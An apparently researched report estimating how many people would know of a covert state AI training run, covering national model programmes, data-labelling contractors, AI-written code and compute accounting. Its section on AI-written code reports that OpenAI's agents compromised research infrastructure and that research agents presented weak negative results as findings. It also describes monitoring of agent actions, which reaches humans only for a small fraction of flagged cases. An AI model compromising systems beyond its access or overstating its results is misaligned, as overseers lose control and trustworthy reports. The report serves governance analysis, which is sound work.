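Upstage chose the size of its first model to fit its hardware and schedule. According to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the company had 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips and wanted to finish pre-training on 20 trillion tokens within three months. It chose 102 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training at that size takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

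Solar Open 2 has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, using roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is larger than its predecessor but took less compute to train because Upstage used fewer, better tokens. In Upstage's own tests, it had the highest average on nine Korean benchmarks, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Upstage built three of those benchmarks itself, and the only closed models in the comparison were OpenAI's and Anthropic's smaller, faster models.

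Solar Open 1 had 28 core contributors, so a government could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit with a few dozen researchers and 480 chips, plus the people who run the cluster. But Upstage relied a good deal on other developers' published work. It closely followed the designs of two existing open models and used open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens of training text.

The two core lists share only 18 people and together name 49, so the number of people who knew the project closely over two models was well above the number who worked on either one. The ten people who appear only on the first list may have left Upstage or moved to other work.

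### The United Arab Emirates and BLOOM

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon-180B on more than 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. The developers' own paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), called this the largest openly documented pre-training run and ranked the model among the three best in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. They signed the paper as "The Falcon LLM Team", which does not show how many people were involved.

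Abu Dhabi's other main programme is K2, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The first K2 model had 65 billion parameters and, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025), needed about 35 per cent fewer FLOP than Meta's Llama 2 70B. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, so K2 took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The university's Institute of Foundation Models then built a successor from scratch. In *K2-V2* (2025), the institute claims better results than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and results close to those of the much larger Qwen3-235B. The institute signed this paper as a team, as Falcon's developers did, but the paper on the first K2 model lists individual authors.

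Far more people worked on BLOOM than on any of these. BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter model for three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. *BLOOM* (2022) argues that this kind of collaboration can produce results that no single research group could achieve.

That claim is hard to accept for the training itself. Google's PaLM paper, from the same year, had 67 authors and described a run more than six times as large. BigScience was so big because it wanted people from many backgrounds to take part, and they worked on the dataset, the tokenizer and the evaluations as well as the model. Its size is good evidence of how many people an open project can attract, but little evidence of how many a state would have to recruit.

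### How far behind the frontier were they?

Frontier companies rarely publish their training compute, so the table compares each programme with a larger run whose compute is known or can be reasonably estimated. The GPT-4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate. The others come from parameter and token counts, except for Apertus, whose team calculated its own.

| Model | People named | Compute (FLOP) | Larger run for comparison | Shortfall |
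|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | hundreds | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 times |
| Falcon-180B, 2023 | signed as a team | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 times |
| K2-65B, paper of January 2025 | individual authors, not counted here | 5.5 × 10²³ | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 69 times |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 102 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 times |
| Solar Open 2, July 2026 | 52 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 35 times |

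The last three shortfalls are minimums, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and other companies have almost certainly trained with more compute since. GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of the current gap. If its 100,000 GPUs had each run for 90 days at the speed of those that trained Apertus, they would have performed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 36 times as much as Apertus used and more than 200 times as much as Solar Open 2. The real figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI's chips are probably faster than the Swiss ones and the 90 days are a guess.

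None of these programmes trained a model at the current frontier with a government's own staff. Apertus comes closest on staff, since most of its contributors work for public institutions, but it used at most a sixth of the compute of frontier models. Falcon was about as close to the frontier of its day, but it was trained on machines that Amazon owned and ran. A secret programme wouldn't appear in this comparison.

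The shortfall seems to have more to do with chips than with people. Upstage chose its model's size based on what it could train with 480 GPUs, and its 28 core contributors could presumably have trained a larger one with more hardware. But they would have needed more people to run the cluster, and perhaps more researchers to make full use of the extra compute.

Some governments already own enough hardware for a much larger run. Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, has a project called AuroraGPT to train language models for science. The project doesn't seem to have published a contributor list like the Swiss one. *AERIS* (2025), a paper about a weather and climate model, describes the laboratory's supercomputer, Aurora, as having 10,624 nodes with six GPUs each, or 63,744 GPUs. At 30 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days, they would perform about 6.8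 × 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the compute of Apertus and nearly twice that of Llama 3.1 405B.

One project would have to use all of Aurora for three months to do this. Scientists in other fields who rely on the machine would notice that their jobs were delayed, even if nobody told them why.

### Who else knows when a state is involved?

Public funding adds people who do not work on the model itself. South Korea's project is the best documented case, because Upstage lists the three awards behind Solar Open 2 with their reference numbers. One award was for computing power, one for data and one for bringing in AI talent from abroad. The ministry ran all three programmes, and a different agency handled each award. The last column of the table is inferred from each body's role.

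| Body | Role in Solar Open 2 | What its staff probably had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and ICT | organised the project | that it existed and what it was for |
| National IT Industry Promotion Agency | supported the computing award | roughly how many chips Upstage received |
| National Information Society Agency | supported the data award | what data the money paid for |
| Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation | supervised the talent award | who was coming to work on it |
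| Lablup | built and ran the clusters | how many chips the run used and for how long |

Officials and engineers tend to know different things about a project. An official who approved it knows what the government wants from it, and so would be the better witness to a banned purpose, but may not be able to tell a run of 10²⁴ FLOP from one of 10²⁵. A Lablup engineer would be the better witness to a breach of a FLOP limit, because they could work out the scale from the number of chips and the length of the job, even without knowing why the ministry paid for it.

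Staff at supercomputer centres add to the headcount too. The Apertus run took up to 38 per cent of the GPUs on Alps, CSCS's supercomputer. CSCS created a separate queue for large jobs and postponed updates on the machines the project was using, so its administrators knew at least that a large job was running. But CSCS also let the model's engineers make some changes to the machines without asking its staff. A covert project could use the same arrangement to limit the administrators' involvement.

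Procurement staff and auditors are harder to count, because none of these programmes names them. A government that buys thousands of chips normally needs people to sign the contract, pay the bill and check later that the money was spent as intended. Most of them wouldn't need to know what the chips were for, but an inspector could use their records to find out how many the government had bought.

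A government that wanted to train a model in secret could involve fewer organisations than South Korea did. Upstage thanks 16 partner organisations, including a medical AI company and a financial clearing house, for expertise, testing and help in spreading the model across industry. A secret training run could do without nearly all of them. The government could also replace the three awards with a single secret budget, which would involve fewer agencies. It would still need people to approve the money, supply the chips and keep them running.

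Even a few people at each body would noticeably raise the chance of exposure. If each person has the 1 per cent chance of speaking assumed earlier, the chance of exposure is 32 per cent with only the 39 core contributors to Solar Open 2. Adding five people at each of the five bodies in the table, which is a guess, makes 64 people and raises the chance to 47 per cent. The increase would be smaller if the government told only its most trusted officials. It would be larger if the project outlasted a change of government, because new ministers and their advisers would have to be told and the old ones would still know.

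## How many people supply human feedback and training data?

Tens of thousands of people write and grade training data for frontier laboratories, far more than the laboratories employ to train the models. One supplier, Mercor, pays about 30,000 contractors, and one of its projects for Meta had more than 5,000 workers at its peak in 2025. These workers see very little of a training run, so most of them couldn't expose a run kept secret.

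### How 40 contractors trained InstructGPT

OpenAI needed only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, which had only learned to continue a text, into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a supplier of training data, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). It selected them with a screening test.

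The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a contractor would prefer A is

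*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being a contractor's preferred answer. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88 per cent. In the last step, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 more prompts, and OpenAI trained it to earn higher scores from the reward model. No contractor had to grade those answers, so OpenAI had automated part of the feedback by 2022.

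OpenAI used to credit this work more openly. Its paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) thanks the contractors by name, but its list of o1 contributors has no group for annotators.

### What the work looks like now

Contractors still compare answers. On Meta's project at Mercor, code-named Musen, they judged which of several models had done better, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Laboratories now also pay experts to write whole tasks. A lawyer might invent a request from a client, draft an ideal reply, and write a rubric, which lists what any good reply must contain, such as the right statute and the filing deadline. During reinforcement learning, another AI model can use the rubric to grade thousands of attempts without the lawyer.

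Other workers help build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with emails, spreadsheets or other software. A model tries to finish a job in one, and a program checks the result. People still have to write the documents and decide what counts as success. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"; 茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor announced in July that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments.

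Some contractors look for harmful output. Briefly's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* describes Rachael Sawyer, who rated text for Google through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. She checked Gemini's summaries of meeting notes and at times had to flag violent and sexually explicit text that the model had produced, which nobody had warned her about.

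Some of the work has become specialised, and the pay reflects that. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relays reports that OpenAI was using Juilliard music students and former investment bankers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* says Mercor pays up to $150 an hour for poets and $250 for dermatologists. By October 2026 recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Less specialised work pays far less. When Mercor ended its Musen project in November 2025, it offered contractors a similar one at $16 an hour, $5 less than before.

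### How many people work for the suppliers?

The published figures count different things.

| Workforce | People | What the figure counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | more than 700,000 | graduates the company says it can call on | early 2026 |
| Mercor | about 30,000 | contractors it pays | August 2026 |
| Mercor's Musen project | more than 5,000 | one client's project at its peak | 2025 |
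| Google's contractors | up to 12,000 | an organiser's estimate for seven to ten firms | May 2025 |
| GlobalLogic | almost 2,000 | specialist raters working for Google | September 2025 |
| xAI | 1,500, then about 1,000 | in-house annotation team before and after layoffs | September 2025 |
| Sama | more than 1,000 | people who lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract | April 2026 |

The table has no reliable figure for Surge AI or Turing, two other large suppliers. Scale AI's total is the least useful because it counts everyone in a pool, not just those who had work in a given week. Adding up the rows would count some people twice, since many contractors sign up with several suppliers.

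The figure of 30,000 for Mercor is hard to interpret because news reports use it for three different measures. Mint reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors during 2025, which would include anyone who left after a week. Business Insider reports that the company managed more than 30,000 in autumn 2025. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) says that Mercor pays 30,000 people a total of more than $4 million every day. These measures are unlikely to all come to the same round number.

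The contractors' pay gives a rough estimate of how much they work. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the average rate at $95 an hour in September 2025. At that rate, $4 million a day pays for about 295,000 hours a week, the work of about 7,400 people at 40 hours each. The average contractor would then work about ten hours a week. If the true average is $50 an hour, which is possible given what Musen paid, the total is equivalent to about 14,000 full-time workers. The $4 million figure seems right. According to 茄子, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or $3.7 million a day.

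The number of people on one client's project is closer to the number who supply data for a training run. Two people on Musen, Mercor's project for Meta, told Business Insider that it had more than 5,000 contractors at its peak, which is about a sixth of Mercor's total. Mercor called the information inaccurate but wouldn't say which part. Even this figure isn't a count for one model, because Meta could use the same ratings for several models and buy more from other suppliers.

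Google's total is less certain. GlobalLogic started with 25 "super raters" in 2023 and had almost 2,000 two years later, according to a Guardian investigation quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). The estimate of 12,000 for all of Google's contractors, reported by The Nation (2025), comes from an organiser who worked with GlobalLogic raters but has no access to Google's contracts.

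NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* reports that xAI cut about 500 of the 1,500 people who annotated data for its chatbot. They worked directly for xAI, so a headcount of the company would probably include them. Days later, according to Business Insider, the annotation team's new head told staff that xAI planned to make the team ten times larger. That would have meant about 10,000 people. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company stopped hiring specialists for the team in June 2026, so the expansion may never have happened.

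There are also many smaller suppliers. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that SOMO, a Dutch research centre, counted almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediaries between them.

### What can a contractor find out?

Contractors often know a project only by its code name and the customer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to discuss the work. Laboratories want this secrecy because the data is valuable. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) calls these datasets a core ingredient of a good model.

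Some workers find out who the client is anyway. People on Musen knew they were working for Meta, and GlobalLogic's raters knew they were rating Gemini. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) covers journalists who did such work through Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. In-house workers know whose model they are training. Khaleda Khan says in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* that she spent six months correcting Grok's transcripts and teaching it Hindi and Urdu. Another journalist in the same article annotated images and flagged language errors for a supplier, Invisible Technologies, and her account doesn't mention a client.

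Contractors can also sometimes guess from a model's output which company made it and roughly how old it is. *I Work in Hollywood* describes grading conversations between users and "the assistant", which it calls one of the major chatbots. The answers seemed to come from an earlier period, when the assistant would readily tell people that they had autism. A contractor who saw answers much better than those of any released model might suspect that a new one existed, though a supplier could attribute them to an update to an old product.

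Contractors cannot reliably judge a model's size from the quality of its answers. In the InstructGPT tests, they preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had trained the smaller model on human feedback, which made its answers better.

Contractors can at least see how large their own project is. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* quotes a contractor on a leading laboratory's project who saw its workforce triple soon after she joined. But the number of annotators is a poor guide to the number of chips, because a laboratory might hire thousands of people to improve a small model or a few dozen to help train a very large one.

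Raters also have trouble telling what their work is for, because they see the same screen whether their scores train a model or only test one. Google says that its raters help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. But internal documents indicate that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system that would rate answers automatically, according to Slashdot's summary of a WIRED report. Both accounts could be true of different projects.

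The supplier knows much more than its contractors. In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor through an open-source program they had tampered with, and may have taken details of how several laboratories train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The breach suggests that an inspector would learn more from a supplier's records, or from the few managers who deal with each laboratory, than from thousands of contractors.

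Some data workers appear to speak out. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet revealed that Meta's smart glasses had captured intimate footage. Arends interviewed a Kenyan worker at Sama, a supplier to Meta, who said that the company then searched for anyone who might have leaked the information and threatened to "deal with" them. Two months later Meta ended a contract and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs. The worker says Sama told staff that the newspaper's report was the reason, although Meta's notice cited only compliance with Kenyan employment law. If the source was a data worker, that person revealed the private footage such workers see, not the scale of a training run.

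The supplier Mercor requires its contractors to use time-tracking software, which it says stops them from billing for hours they haven't worked or using AI to do the job. A lawsuit accuses the company of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the data with clients, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Mercor disputes the claims in the lawsuits against it.

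### How far has AI replaced them?

AI has taken over much of the routine grading, but laboratories still pay people to decide what a model should learn. DeepSeek's report on R1 is the clearest case of a developer using fewer human examples. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked answers. A program checked the model's mathematics answers against known results and ran its code against tests. But DeepSeek had annotators clean up some of the examples used to train R1 itself.

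Other developers, such as the Olmo 3 team and Upstage, use existing models to write some of their training text. Those models often learned from human feedback, so this approach partly reuses the work of past annotators. It works best where a program can check the answer. No simple test can tell good legal advice from bad, which helps explain the $400 hourly rate.

The recent layoffs mostly fit this pattern. xAI cut generalists and said it would hire specialists in fields such as medicine and finance. Google, however, laid off 200 raters in a group that required a master's degree or a doctorate, and those who remained feared they were training their own replacement.

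Laboratories' spending shows no sign that they will soon stop using people. Microsoft AI's 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1 still mentions outside annotators. Mercor's revenue rose 70 per cent in a year to $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from model developers. The number of people may not have grown with the revenue. Mercor's daily payments rose from $1.5 million in autumn 2025 to more than $4 million in August 2026, while its stated number of contractors stayed at about 30,000. Either the contractors work longer hours, or experts have replaced cheaper workers, or the figure of 30,000 is out of date.

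Some researchers expect reinforcement learning environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks. While trying to raise money, Mercor told investors that model developers would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. That forecast depends mostly on finding new customers.

A developer can also reuse each expert's work, because a model can practise on the same task many times. If a project needed 10,000 graded tasks and each took five hours to write and check, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 person-years.

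### How many of them would know about a secret run?

A government could probably train a capable model in secret without hiring any outside supplier. OpenAI needed about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and DeepSeek named 31 annotators for V3. A government could choose that many people for their loyalty and fill the gaps with public datasets and AI-generated feedback. It might get a less polished chatbot than Meta can with thousands of raters, but it may not need a polished one.

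If the organisers told 40 such annotators that the project was secret, the chance of exposure would rise from 33 per cent, for a core team of 40 alone, to 55 per cent. This keeps the earlier assumption that each person has a 1 per cent chance of speaking. The increase would be much smaller if the organisers described the work as an ordinary chatbot project.

A secret run that used a commercial supplier would involve far more people, but few of them would have anything to report. If 5,000 contractors worked on it and one in a hundred realised that an undeclared model existed, 50 people would know about it in addition to the core team, and the chance of exposure would rise to 60 per cent. One in a hundred is a guess and may be too high, since thousands of legitimate projects look the same to contractors. The supplier's managers would be a greater danger to the organisers, particularly if those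 managers were abroad. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor, an American company, wants Chinese model developers as clients, but a secret Chinese project would be wise to avoid it.

Almost no contractors would know the scale of a training run. They are more likely to learn its purpose, because their tasks can reveal it. A chemist who writes rubrics for making nerve agents would understand at once what the model was meant to do, while someone who ranks answers about holiday plans would learn nothing of interest to an inspector.

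Timing also limits what contractors could report. They can write prompts and answers before the new model exists, but they can't judge the model's answers until it has learned enough to produce them. By then the developer has usually finished most or all of pre-training, so a contractor who recognised a forbidden model would often be reporting it after the developer had broken the compute limit.

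## Does AI-written code reduce the number of people needed?

AI probably reduces the number of people needed to repeat a training run, but there is no public sign that it has shrunk the teams working at the frontier. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, when the company had about two and a half times as many technical employees as a year earlier. OpenAI gives a growing share of its research to agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), yet in March it planned to add about 3,500 people by the end of the year.

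### What the companies measure

Anthropic published its code figures in its share-offering filing. Rai reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution", which could be one line or a large set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections. It concedes that outsiders haven't verified several of its operating figures, and it has a commercial reason to publish impressive ones because it sells a programming agent, Claude Code.

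The two figures don't fit together easily. If engineers still wrote 10 per cent of a volume that had grown 45-fold, each would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as the average engineer's entire output in 2024, which is hard to believe. For each engineer's hand-written code just to stay level, Claude's share would have to be about 98 per cent. Either the true share is well above 90 per cent, or "contributions" and "volume" measure different things.

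Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures research tasks instead of code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research was at level 4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, where AI works with no person involved.

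Anthropic worked out these shares from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. The index also measures work rather than jobs, and if Claude leads a quarter of the tasks, Anthropic still needs someone to supervise each of those tasks.

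OpenAI made a similar announcement eleven days earlier. *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem.

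OpenAI's figures on longer tasks are more useful for estimating how many people are needed. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used another AI system to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

### Forty-five times the code, twice the progress

The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on headcount, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

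| Measure at Anthropic | Change | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day | more than 45 times | 2024 | company records |
| Productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times | working without AI | staff's own estimates |
| Technical employees | about 2.5 times | September 2025 | calculated from the filing and Anthropic's staff study |
| Speed of benchmark progress | about 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's estimate |

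The staff estimates come from informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such estimates deserve little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge these effects.

By this crude measure, progress per technical employee fell by about a quarter (1.9 ÷ 2.5 = 0.76). This could have happened without Anthropic's researchers getting worse at their jobs, because many of the new employees work on products and each further gain in capability may be harder to find than the last. But the figures are not evidence that a laboratory making faster progress needs fewer people.

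METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, even with all its new staff. AI agents therefore seem to have contributed more to the acceleration than hiring did.

All of this is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Companies' own accounts can also understate the acceleration, as METR concluded Anthropic's public risk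 report had done in August.

### Can agents do the research as well?

Agents can now do much of the engineering in AI research, but the best independent test found them poor at the research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credit. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

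The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed much the same hypotheses as the human researchers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

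Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to test some of Anthropic's newer ones.

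Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite one project in which agents beat human experts at optimising the training of a small language model. Much of the work on a frontier run can be scored too, since engineers can measure how fast a cluster processes text or whether a repair worked. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly use agents to monitor runs, a job for which it credited 24 people on GPT-4. The group that monitors runs could shrink sooner than the group that decides what to train.

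### Where the saved labour goes

Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes a share *f* of the work and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If coding were 60 per cent of the work, an assumed figure, and AI made it 45 times faster, the whole job would go 2.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 2.5, because the other 40 per cent would take as long as before. Human review of Claude's code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

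A manager could use a 2.4-fold gain to do the same work with about 40 per cent of the staff, or to do 2.4 times as much work with the same staff. Frontier laboratories seem to prefer doing more work. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開* reports that they gained mainly by producing more, not by saving time. They would not otherwise have done 27 per cent of the work that Claude helped with. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company's computing power had also grown.

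Agents are an expense on top of payroll. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices. At Anthropic, the value of staff Claude use at list prices passed monthly personnel costs (excluding stock) in April 2026, Rai reports, and the company kept hiring.

Making code easier to produce also makes some human decisions harder. When researchers can prepare far more experiments, they compete for the same chips, and someone has to choose which experiments to run. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what its agents write. People also have to deal with the agents' failures. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. Its teams then had to rebuild their workflows under tighter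 restrictions.

These limits may not last. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, though thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If reviewing code and choosing experiments become as easy to automate as writing code, the Amdahl calculation will no longer be a reason to expect jobs to survive.

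### A fixed target and a moving one

The effect on team size depends on whether the team has a fixed target. A team matching an existing model can stop when it gets there, so any time agents save reduces the work left for people. OpenAI claimed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The evidence for this is thin, since Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't mention it in its 81-page safety report. Still, the claim fits estimates from Hugging Face and Lambert that a few engineers can now repeat work that once took a larger team, and agents should reduce the number needed further.

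Work on frontier models has no point at which it is finished, so a laboratory that used agents to halve its team would fall behind a rival that kept everyone and ran twice as many experiments. The core team may stay about the same size for years while its members spend less time writing code and more time judging results. It could even grow if each new kind of training needs its own specialists.

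A government that only wanted to exceed a fixed compute limit in secret would be in the first position. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of speaking, as assumed earlier, using agents to cut its core team from 40 people to 20 would lower the chance of exposure from 33 to 18 per cent. With ten people, the chance would be 10 per cent. The government would also need access to the agents. A foreign company that rented them out could see much of the work, so it would be safer to run an open model on the government's own machines.

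### What would show which is happening?

Total headcount and the length of a contributor list can't distinguish the two cases. The most direct test of the fixed case would be to repeat an old run. A laboratory could ask a small team to match one of its models from two years earlier, using today's agents and a similar number of chips, and record every hour people spent.

For frontier models, the useful figure is the number of person-years spent on each successive model, broken down by task. That number should fall from one model to the next if agents are replacing people, or hold steady while experiments per person rise if the laboratory is reinvesting the time saved. OpenAI has published a trend for experiments but nothing on person-years. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its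 systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. Those evaluators may be able to collect both figures.

Agents also leave records that an inspector could ask for. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, roughly ten for every technical employee. Every action passes through an automatic monitor, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. From logs like these, an inspector could learn which experiments a laboratory ran and when, and perhaps how many chips each one used. The inspector could read them even if nobody was willing to speak, so they could partly make up for the loss of human witnesses if teams do get smaller.

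An inspector would need software to search that much material, because even Anthropic's own staff see very little of it. Of roughly 100,000 transcripts that the system flags each week, about 50 reach a person. The laboratory also controls the logs, so it could delete or alter them. It would probably resist sharing them, given how much it withheld from METR's published assessment. The organisers of a covert run could keep its agents on a separate cluster and save no logs. Agent logs would therefore help an inspector more in checking declared runs than in finding undeclared ones.

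## Which jobs reveal the full scale of a run?

Roughly 20 to 75 people would know the full scale of a run staffed like GPT-4's, or could work it out from what they see at work. This estimate is based on the job headings in OpenAI's contributor list, because laboratories don't publish who has access to which figures. Scale here means the total number of operations, which the draft treaty would cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. An insider can calculate that total in two ways from numbers that staff see in ordinary work.

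### Two ways to calculate the total

The model formula uses the size of the model and the amount of text:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula applies to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Text that the model sees twice counts twice. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some smaller calculations.

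The hardware formula uses the machines:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in theory. Chips fall short of it because they have to wait for data from memory and from each other. Time includes only the time spent training, so anyone who knows only the start and end dates has to subtract the stoppages. Engineers call the average speed, including stoppages, goodput. In an example from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a system that spends 10 per cent of its time recovering from failures has a goodput of 0.9 times its normal speed.

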